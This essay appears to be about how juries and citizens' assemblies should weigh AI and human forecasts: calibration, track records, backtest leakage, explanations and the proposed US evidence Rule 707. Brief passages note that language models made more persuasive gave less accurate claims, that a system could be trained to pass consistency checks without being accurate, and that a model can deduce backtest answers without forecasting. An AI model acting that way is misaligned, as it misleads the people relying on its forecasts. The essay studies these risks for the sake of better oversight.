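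They also ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 people who answered questions afterwards, the range had no detectable effect on trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) studied 10,519 participants in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They found at most a slight loss of trust in Covid-19 figures and no loss of trust in the source of those figures.

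Some people's reactions differ from the average. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older studies in which 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite. All these studies concerned facts about the present. The loss of trust should be even smaller for forecasts, since Joslyn finds that people already expect them to be uncertain.

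A small loss of trust may be right, because an uncertain figure deserves less weight than a certain one. It is more worrying that when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people's sense of the uncertainty barely changed. Perhaps nobody can tell, without context, whether a range of 140,000 unemployed people is wide or narrow. An assembly can get that context by asking what it would decide at each end of the range. A range of prices for nuclear waste would have meant much more to the South Australian jurors if they had been told that the lowest price turned a profit into a loss.

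A range can also leave out the largest source of uncertainty. The published rate for a Static-99R score of 6 is 17.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.8% to 19.6%. That interval is for the average rate among men with this score, and an individual man's risk may fall outside it. It also doesn't include uncertainty about which comparison group to use. In the high-risk group, the rate for the same score is 25.7%. A juror who hears "between 16% and 20%" may think that the expert has accounted for everything.

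*Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, points out that "between 10% and 90%" is also ambiguous because it could mean that every expert is unsure, or that some experts say 10% and others 90%. In the second case, an assembly should hear from both camps. The forecaster should therefore explain where the range comes from. The systematic review *Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings* reports that this also helps people understand the range.

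### What 50% leaves out

Suppose two forecasters each give a 50% chance that a grant scheme will meet its target. The first has data on 200 similar schemes, of which 100 succeeded. The second has data on two, of which one succeeded. A simple rule for such estimates, due to the mathematician Laplace, is:

(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

It gives 101/202 for the first forecaster and 2/4 for the second, so both forecasts are 50%. If three more schemes then succeed, the first forecast rises to 104/205, or 50.7%, and the second to 5/7, or 71%.

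If the assembly must decide today and has no other evidence, both forecasts support the same decision. If it can wait, waiting is worth more with the second forecast, because a little more evidence could change that forecast a great deal. If members know something relevant themselves, they should give it much more weight against the second forecast than against the first.

A probability also doesn't show whether anyone has tested the forecaster on similar cases. The bedridden man gets the same 15% as a healthy man with the same record. Changing the number's format can't fix this, so the forecaster has to add a sentence about how the case is unusual.

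People seem able to use a statement of the forecaster's confidence when it accompanies a forecast. Padilla and colleagues showed participants forecasts of night temperatures in Peru, where cold can kill farmers' alpacas, and asked them to decide whether to send aid. Each forecast was a chart of stacked dots, with each dot standing for an equal share of the probability. Some participants also read how confident the forecaster was. They became more cautious when the dots were more spread out and when the forecaster was less sure. Padilla and colleagues recommend that forecasters state their confidence in words next to the numbers.

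Adding a confidence rating to a forecast could lead people to count the same doubt twice. A forecaster who distrusts the model may already have spread out the dots on the chart to allow for that, and a reader who then sees "low confidence" will allow for it again. The forecaster should state whether the probability already includes the doubt.

### How sure an AI sounds

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question, but users normally see only its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared those probabilities with people's confidence in the answers. Their 301 participants read three models' answers to exam and trivia questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

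When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. They also struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal probabilities favoured the right one 75–78% of the time, but people's estimates did so only 59–60% of the time, not much better than guessing. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

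Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the answers. Answers that began "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, and those that began "I am sure" raised it. Longer explanations also raised confidence, but didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The study's measure of this ability was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could be due to chance. A long explanation accompanying a forecast may therefore make an assembly more confident without helping it spot a bad forecast.

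First-person doubt was useful when it matched the model's internal probability. The researchers selected cases where the answer was worded as unsure when the model's internal confidence was low, and as sure when it was high. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because the cases were selected from existing data, this is weaker evidence than a new experiment with matched wording would provide.

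Even then, people's answers to the exam questions did not improve. They had learned when to doubt the model but didn't know enough to correct it. Across all the exam questions, when people changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A lay body is better placed in one respect, because it can respond to "I am not sure" by postponing the decision or calling a witness.

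The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may convey their uncertainty better. The effect of length seems more likely to last, since it comes from how people read. One possible cause of the overconfident prose may also last. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that developers train models on people's preferences, and that people prefer long, detailed explanations.

Showing the probability itself avoids the problem of tone, but only if the probability is calibrated. Forecaster D from the first section gives 60% for events that happen 80% of the time. An assembly with a threshold of 75% that accepts D's figure will fail to act when it should. If an overconfident forecaster gives 95% for events that happen 60% of the time, the same assembly will act when it shouldn't. The assembly can't detect either error from the number, however clearly it is presented. Before a body sees a forecaster's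 stated probability, someone needs to have compared many of that forecaster's earlier probabilities with the outcomes.

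## What can a track record prove, and how should it be reported?

A few hundred forecasts with known outcomes can show that one forecaster is slightly better than another, and a few dozen can expose serious miscalibration. This is true only if somebody recorded every forecast before its outcome and the forecaster hasn't changed much since. Few track records meet these conditions on the questions that juries and assemblies face.

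### How many forecasts are enough?

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and one has a Brier score 0.02 lower than the other. That gap is an average, and the gap on single questions varies a lot. If its standard deviation is 0.15, the average over n questions has a standard error of 0.15/√n, which is roughly how far luck will move it. Researchers usually want a gap of at least two standard errors before they credit it to skill:

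2 × 0.15 / √n = 0.02, so n = (0.30 / 0.02)² = 225

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives a rule for estimating the 0.15. The standard deviation due to luck in the outcomes is at most the typical difference between the two forecasters' probabilities. So 0.15 suits forecasters who typically differ by 15 percentage points. If they typically differ by 10 points, 100 questions are enough. MacKay won a World Cup prediction tournament at the University of York by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that the win was probably lucky.

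Even 225 questions may not be enough, because if the true gap is 0.02, about half of all tests of that length will show a smaller one by chance. A test needs 441 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, which is then about 2.8 standard errors. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) uses this stricter standard to calculate the smallest difference a leaderboard can detect. On one leaderboard of models that extrapolate series of numbers, no two neighbours in the top ten differed significantly.

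Large calibration errors show up sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to events that happen 20% of the time. If 10% were right, the share of events that happen across n forecasts would have a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / n), or 0.3/√n. With 36 forecasts, the gap of 0.1 is two standard errors. The body would expect about four of the 36 events to happen if 10% is right and about seven if 20% is.

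All 36 forecasts must be of about 10%, and a record of 200 forecasts may contain only 20 like that. Detecting a smaller error takes far more forecasts. Researchers would have to follow about 570 men with a stated risk of 15% to find out that their true rate of reoffending is 18%.

These numbers also hold only if the events are independent. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 items, made up of 322 questions each asked at five dates. A forecaster who misjudges an election in March will probably misjudge it in April too, so 322 is the safer count. Even that may be too high if one event, such as an election, decides many of the questions.

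### Records that flatter the forecaster

A Brier score means little without a comparison. Someone who knows only the base rate, b, and forecasts it every time will score b × (1 − b) on average. That is 0.25 where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten, so the same method looks much better in the drier place.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes 1,499 machine-written questions, of which 29% resolved as yes. Anyone who answered 29% every time would get a Brier score of about 0.21, where lower is better. A system that scored 0.20 would barely improve on that, even though it would clearly beat the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. Answering 29% every time requires no knowledge of the individual questions, so the system would have shown almost none. Similarly, if 15% of a group of men reoffend, giving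 every man a 15% risk scores 0.1275, and a risk tool that scored 0.12 would have only 6% less error.

MacKay warns that there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of events. Ideally, both forecasters answer the same questions. Where that is impossible, researchers can subtract an estimate of each question's difficulty from its score and add back the average difficulty, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains. Any errors in the difficulty estimates carry over into the adjusted scores.

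An average score can also hide the skill a body needs most. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 toss-up questions and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but says 50% to the toss-ups scores 0.125, where lower is better. Another, who knows only the base rate of the rare events but has some skill on the toss-ups, scores about 0.10. An assembly planning for floods would want the first forecaster, although the second has the better score.

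A calibration test can favour the less useful forecast. In another of their examples, 100 cardinals are candidates for pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. One who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest looks badly calibrated, because one of the five favourites, or 20%, wins. Yet the second forecast is more useful, and its Brier score is about 14% lower.

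Sellers can also choose which forecasts to show. Someone who answers 200 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will get about 100 right, and could publish only those. Some omissions are more innocent. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models declined to answer a few questions, mostly political ones, and scores each model on the questions it did answer. Many of an assembly's questions are political, so it should ask how many questions a system left out, and which.

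### The lucky winner

Picking the winner of a large contest is a poor way to find the best forecaster. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated contests in which 300 contestants forecast 100 events, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won.

The best contestants all gave nearly the true probabilities, so their scores were nearly the same. Those who typically missed by 10 points did worse on average, but their scores varied more. There were also so many of them that a few missed mostly in the direction of what happened. The effect is weaker when even the best contestants make sizeable errors. Aldous also notes that real contestants tend to err in the same direction because they read the same news, which the simulation leaves out.

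Contestants can make winning a less reliable sign of accuracy by deliberately taking risks. Paleka, Goel and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted structuring the answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. A contestant who treats a close election as certain, and answers every related question accordingly, will do either very well or very badly. A body that hears only from winners should therefore ask how they did on a later set of questions.

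By then the winning system may no longer exist. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that ForecastBench waits 50 days after a model's first forecast before listing it, so that enough questions have resolved. A developer can release a successor in that time. An old record could also be misleading if the model stays the same but gets a new search tool. In Wang and colleagues' tests, letting models search for information raised their scores by an average of 3.4 points on the 100-point Brier Index.

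A model's track record still has some value after the model is updated. The developer could run the old and new versions on the same new questions. If their probabilities rarely differ by more than a few points, most of what the body knows about the old version should apply to the new one.

### Tests on past events

Live tests are slow, so developers often use backtests, in which a system forecasts past events using only information from before they happened. A backtest gives a score at once, but the answers can leak into the information the system uses.

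Paleka, Goel and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A backtest run in 2025 can include this question only if its answer is already known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer must be no. If a system has information that it is in a backtest, it can deduce this without forecasting. The researchers found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be deduced this way.

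Search engines can also leak information about later events. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned mostly results about American politics, a connection few people would have made before the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A model may also have learned the outcome from its training text.

Even a slight leak inflates a score considerably. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) assumes that leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome. This multiplies the error by 1 − w and the squared error by (1 − w)². Suppose a model would forecast 40% without leaked information, and the event happened. If the leak moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09, a reduction of 75%.

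The usual way to detect leaks is to compare a model's scores on events before and after the cutoff of its training data. Zhang and Stadie show that this check doesn't work. Four of the five leading models they tested failed it on questions that had all resolved after the models' cutoffs, where no leak was possible. Models know more about the period just before the cutoff, so they forecast events soon after it better than later ones, which looks like a leak. Passing the check doesn't prove that a backtest is free of leaks either.

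Careful researchers can reduce the problem. Wang and colleagues had a separate model screen the roughly 300,000 web pages that their forecasters requested, and it withheld 16% of them. But a set of questions stops being a fair test once developers train models on later text that may reveal the answers. A lay body can't judge how well such screening worked, so it should give most weight to forecasts recorded before the outcomes were known.

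### When nobody sees the outcome

Suppose a jury confines every man a tool rates as high risk and releases the rest, 5% of whom reoffend. The tool's record looks good because few of the men it rated as safe reoffended, but the record would be the same whether 60% or 6% of the confined men would have reoffended if released. Deciding more cases this way would not show the jury which confinements were unnecessary.

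Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions.

Occasionally the outcomes can be observed. After a court ruling in 1966, New York moved 967 patients out of its hospitals for the "criminally insane", where psychiatrists had considered them among the state's most dangerous. Steadman reports that the follow-up showed the psychiatrists had overestimated the danger. Lave and Zimring, in *Assessing the Real Risk of Sexually Violent Predators*, describe a California study of untreated men who had left a locked facility for such offenders. Within 4.8 years, police had arrested 6.5% of them for a new sex crime. Lave and Zimring accuse the state's mental health department of suppressing the study, which is a reason to ask who keeps a record as well as what it contains.

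Neither case tests a particular score. The California figure counts only arrests, and the men it covers may have been less dangerous than those who stayed. Still, both cases show how long a belief about danger can last when the people who hold it never see it tested.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) discusses a partial remedy that uses differences between decision-makers. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges more or less at random. Out of every 100, a strict judge releases 50, of whom 5 offend, and a lenient judge releases 70, of whom 11 offend. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the extra 20 defendants, whom the strict judge would have jailed, account for 6 offences, an estimated rate of 30%. This method gives no estimate for the 30 whom both would jail, and it would hardly work in the Texas commitment trials,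 where 25 of 26 juries made the same decision.

A forecast can change the outcome it is later scored against. If a model gives a 70% chance that a hospital will run out of beds, and the managers open a new ward in time, the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.49 even though the warning was useful. The opposite error, in which a wrong forecast makes itself come true, is more dangerous. If doctors stop treating a patient because a model predicts no recovery, and the patient dies, the forecast counts as correct even if treatment would have worked.

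A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by stating what the forecast assumes, such as "nobody opens a new ward". If the managers do open one, the forecast can't be scored and should be counted separately. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) separates cases this way for patients with brain injuries, scoring predictions normally where the outcome is certain and comparing the rest with experts' guesses about what would have happened. Those guesses are better than nothing, but a model whose predictions match them may just share the experts' mistakes.

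### Checks that need no outcomes

An assembly that wants forecasts for 2050 can't wait for the outcomes, but it can check whether a system's answers fit together. Suppose it puts three questions to an AI forecaster in separate sessions:

- How likely is the government to adopt the grant? 50%.
- If it does, how likely is the scheme to meet its target? 60%.
- How likely is it that the government adopts the grant *and* the scheme meets its target? 40%.

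The third answer should equal the first multiplied by the second, which is 30%. At least one of the three must therefore be wrong, though the check doesn't reveal which. Someone who could bet against the system at these odds, with the second bet refunded if there is no grant, could guarantee a profit of 10p for every £1 staked on the third answer being wrong:

| What happens | Sell a £1 bet on both, for 40p | Buy a £1 bet on the target, for 60p | Buy a 60p bet on the grant, for 30p | Total |
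|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | +40p | 0 (refunded) | −30p | +10p |
| Grant, target missed | +40p | −60p | +30p | +10p |
| Grant, target met | −60p | +40p | +30p | +10p |

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of ten checks of this kind on the models of the time. Models that did badly on the check in the example also tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. The check in the earlier heat pump example, which adds the probabilities of an event and its opposite, was less informative. Its correlation was 0.60 on the forecasting website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where the models that failed it more often were, if anything, more accurate.

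These correlations come from a small number of models, and they arise partly because better models tend to be better at everything. Small contradictions also don't matter much, so a model that gives 48% on one run and 50% on the next can still be useful.

Passing the checks doesn't show that a system is accurate. One that answers 50% to every question passes several of them. In the example, a system that answered 80%, 90% and 72% would be consistent even if governments hardly ever adopt such grants. Developers could also train a system to pass. When Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve. An assembly can therefore use these checks to find answers it should question, but they don't replace a track record.

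### What people do with an accuracy figure

Even an honest record helps only if people use it sensibly. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes an experiment in which 1,994 people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Everyone saw the same model predictions, but some people were told nothing about the model's accuracy on earlier cases, while others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%.

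People told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than the rest. After 20 cases, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of them. The stated accuracy then mattered much less, explaining about 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched, down from about 6%. In a second experiment, with 757 people, whether the stated accuracy was 60% or 90% had no detectable effect once people learned that the model had been right only 55% of the time.

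Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the task with 1,224 people and also showed them the model's confidence in each prediction. After 20 cases, the accuracy people had observed had a much larger effect on switching (0.75 standard deviations) than the stated accuracy (0.19). The model's confidence had no reliable effect. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may have relied too much on a few cases.

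That criticism seems too harsh for their own experiment. Where the two figures conflicted, the gap was large. Some people read that the model was 90% accurate and then learned that it had got 11 out of 20 right. A 90% accurate model would score that low less than once in 10,000 samples of 20, so people had good reason to discard the stated figure. The 2019 experiment is better evidence of overreaction. A 90% accurate model gets 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so a score of 16 should only slightly weaken a claim based on a large data set. A lawyer could easily exploit this overreaction by showing a jury 20 selected cases.

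A bare percentage can also raise people's trust when it shouldn't. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trying to spot deceptive reviews trusted a machine more when they saw any statement of its accuracy, even 50%. Explaining the percentage as a frequency removed almost all of this effect at 50%. However, *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies made an accuracy figure easier to understand but did not necessarily improve people's reliance on the system.

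It is less clear whether people overreact to seeing errors one at a time. In the 2015 business-school experiments, people abandoned a better forecaster after watching it make mistakes, which suggests that they do. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected an image-recognition system's errors trusted it less than people who did not, whether or not its accuracy changed. But correcting the errors may have lowered trust more than seeing them did. Rechkemmer and Yin also cite a study in which an equal number of correct decisions did not fully restore the trust lost to errors.

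None of these experiments directly compared people who saw a list of individual errors with people who saw only the total for the same cases. Until one does, it is probably safest to give the total first, next to the total for whatever the body would use instead, and let members see the individual errors afterwards.

### A one-page record

A lay body could ask for the record below before it hears a forecast. The entries are for an imaginary AI system that predicts whether local grant schemes will meet their targets.

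| What to ask | Example of an answer | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did you test, and what has changed? | Version 3, January to June 2026. New search tool since August. | The record may describe a system that no longer exists. |
| When did it make the forecasts? | All before the outcomes were known. | Answers can leak into backtests. |
| What happened to every question? | 300 asked: 240 scored, 12 declined, 13 unclear, 35 schemes cancelled. | Sellers can leave out failures. |
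| How many separate events were there? | 240 schemes in 90 towns. | Repeated forecasts of one event add little evidence. |
| What was the Brier score? | 0.155. | It measures overall accuracy. |
| What would the base rate alone have scored? | 0.21, since 30% of schemes met their targets. | Easy questions make any forecaster look good. |
| How did the best alternative do on the same questions? | Council officials scored 0.175. The gap is 0.02, give or take 0.02. | The body needs to know which forecaster is better, and how much could be luck. |
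| How often did events happen at each probability? | Given 10%: 12 of 120. Given 40%: 30 of 80. Given 80%: 30 of 40. | A decision threshold is useful only if the probabilities are right. |
| How many cases were like ours? | 22 heat pump schemes, too few to score separately. | An average can hide weakness on rare or unusual cases. |
| How did you choose this system? | Best of 12 on earlier questions, then tested on these. | The winner of a contest may have been lucky. |
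| Which outcomes did the forecast hide or change? | Councils cancelled 30 of the 35 schemes after a forecast below 20%. | Nobody knows whether those forecasts were right. |
| Do its answers to related questions agree? | 5 of 50 sets were off by more than 5 points. | Contradictions reveal errors even when outcomes are decades away. |

Few forecasters could fill in every line, but a blank line is also informative. The modellers in South Australia would have had to report that they had scored no forecasts of the price of storing other countries' nuclear waste, because nobody had ever paid for it. The jurors could then have learned this on the first morning.

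## What should be disclosed about a forecaster, and who can check it for the body?

Independent test results and a plain list of what a forecast leaves out usually help a lay body more than an explanation of how the forecaster reached its number. Explanations make people more willing to accept a forecast, whether or not it is right. A lay body can't run tests itself, so it depends on someone else to check the forecaster. American judges have spent three years discussing what that check should involve for machine evidence.

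| What the body learns | What members can do with it | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of the forecast | Look up the facts it cites and notice contradictions | Whether those facts justify 15% and not 30% |
| The inputs and assumptions | Spot a missing fact, avoid counting one twice, ask for another scenario | Whether the formula weighs the inputs properly |
| The makers' interests | Ask for a second forecast from someone with no stake | How far the first forecast is off, if at all |
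| The results of independent tests | Decide how much weight the forecast deserves | Whether their own case resembles the tested ones |

### Do explanations help people spot a bad forecast?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had 3,800 people predict the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two facts about each apartment or eight. Those who saw the two-fact formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

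A juror who sees all ten Static-99R items and their points might similarly be less likely to notice that none of them covers a stroke. One sentence saying that the score does not account for the man's health would probably help more than the full formula, though the apartment experiments did not test this.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had participants judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer logic questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations of the advice did not improve them further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

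An explanation with this effect can still raise accuracy. Suppose a machine is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and people accept 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. An explanation then raises both rates by ten points. The number of questions people get right goes from 66 to 72:

Without an explanation: 80 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.5 = 66

With an explanation: 80 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.4 = 72

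With the explanation, people trust the machine more but are no better at telling good advice from bad. The extra trust helps here because the machine is accurate enough. On a set of unusual questions where it is right only 40 times in 100, the same explanation would lower their score from 58 to 56. Extra trust in accurate machines may be part of why people in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis gained more from AI that explained its advice.

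Explanations can help people reject bad advice if they make the advice easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes to solve with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much less work than solving the maze. A forecast is harder to check than a maze solution. An assembly member can confirm that a newspaper reported what an AI forecaster cites, but cannot confirm that the right probability is 7%.

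The findings for language models are much the same. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested 308 people and found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. A body could therefore ask for sources and put the same question to the system several times, so that members can see where its explanations conflict.

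A more persuasive model may be less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Changes to training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Political opinions aren't forecasts, but assembly members who feel convinced after a long conversation with an AI forecaster should not count that feeling as evidence that the forecast is accurate.

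### When citizens chose between accuracy and an explanation

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two British citizens' juries that considered how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. The jurors compared three imaginary AI systems. The more accurate a system was, the less it explained its decisions. The jurors preferred accuracy for medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, but valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice.

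They thought people could learn from an explanation and improve their prospects, and that it would help others find and correct bias. These reasons had little to do with better predictions. A man facing commitment may likewise be owed an explanation he can contest, even if it doesn't help jurors predict what he will do.

The exercise also told the jurors exactly how accurate each system was, which real bodies usually don't know. If the only accuracy figures come from sellers, a body that tries to pick the more accurate system will pick the one whose seller claims the highest accuracy.

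### Why declaring an interest can backfire

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who had a better look at the jar suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Only some of the people advised by the second group learned about this conflict of interest.

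| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Average final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From an accurate estimate | about $16 | about $14 |
| From a high estimate, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| From a high estimate, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but the advisers had raised it by more than that extra discount. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate to offset the discount they expect and feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

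Disclosing a conflict of interest may ease the conscience of the people who choose a formula's comparison group or scenarios. An evaluator who has told the jury "the prosecution is paying me" might feel more comfortable presenting the high-risk table. Disclosure can work better when people can still avoid the conflict. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers who would have to disclose a conflict often chose not to have one. An assembly should therefore announce, before it hires any modellers, that it will publish their interests. If it learns of a conflict only later, as happened with South Australia's nuclear waste model, it does better to get a second forecast than to guess how far to discount the first.

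### What outsiders find

*Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) found that risk tools performed better in studies by their designers than in studies by other people. In the designers' studies, the odds of having a high-risk rating were about 6 times as high for people who went on to offend as for people who did not. In the independent studies, they were about 3 times as high. The designers may have used their tools more carefully. Even so, the independent figure is the better guide for a jury, because the 'forecast it hears comes from an ordinary evaluator using the tool.

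Outsiders can test a forecaster without seeing how it works. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) did this in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of American hospitals used a secret formula from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to the developer, a patient who got sepsis had a higher score than one who did not 76% to 83% of the time. Wong and colleagues compared the scores with what happened in about 38,000 hospital stays and found that the figure was 63%. At the alarm level they studied, the formula missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic has since revised the formula, so these results describe an old version.

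The test needed only the scores, the outcomes and permission to publish. A seller can allow all three without revealing its formula, so trade secrecy is a poor excuse for having no independent results.

### How American judges screen experts

In American federal courts, a judge checks expert evidence before the jury hears it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony is based on enough facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested questions for judges to ask about a method, such as whether anyone has tested it, how often it is wrong, and whether other scientists accept it.

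The test offers some protection against experts who rely on software they don't understand. Daniel Capra, a law professor, collected examples in an April memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules. In a patent case, a court rejected an expert's use of a program because he could not explain how it calculated its scores. In a New York dispute over a trust, an expert had checked his figures with Microsoft's Copilot but could not remember what he had asked it. The judge tried Copilot and got a different answer each time.

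Jurors don't attend these hearings, and they may take the judge's decision to admit evidence as an endorsement. *The Gatekeeper Effect* (Schweitzer and Saks, 2009) found that people were more persuaded by expert evidence when they saw it in a trial, apparently because they assumed a judge had reviewed it. But a judge who admits a score has found only that the method is probably reliable enough for the jury to consider.

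The screening also has a gap, because Rule 702 covers only witnesses who testify as experts. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. Capra's memo describes a mail theft trial in which a woman had posted an Apple tracking device to herself and followed it to the defendant's home. She could not say how the device worked, but she had first tested it by posting it to her brother. The appeal court accepted her testimony under a much weaker rule, which requires evidence that a process gives accurate results.

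Her test made sense for a tracker because she could find out whether it had reached her brother. A witness who types a question about reoffending into a chatbot can't make a similar check.

### Proposed Rule 707

The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The rule would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert and Rule 702 would cover the same evidence if it came from a witness. A court could admit the evidence "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702 (a)-(d)", according to the draft quoted by Law360. The rule would exempt "the output of basic scientific instruments". It would not affect the score in a Texas commitment trial, because a psychologist presents that score in a state court.

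The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments before the 16 February deadline. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

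Opponents disagreed about what was wrong with the rule. The Washington Legal Foundation objected in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth is right that the rule would add a hurdle where there is hardly any now. Some lawyers might still read it as permission not to bring their expert to court.

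The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, accepted that some rule might be needed. But it thought this one could cover location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit, according to the law firm Proskauer. Proskauer also reports a worry about the cost of technical experts. Because whoever offers the evidence would bear that cost, the rule would protect a defendant who can't afford to challenge police software but hurt one who wants to use software to prove an alibi.

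In response, the committee rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The new text keeps the four requirements and adds that the other side must get reasonable notice. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

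The notes to the new draft list what a judge should consider:

- whether the training data represent the kind of people involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records it keeps, and whether someone can reproduce its output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether they and the other side have access to it
- whether the other side knows enough about how and why it works

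An assembly could put the same questions to any modeller, and most of them overlap with the one-page record of a forecaster's results.

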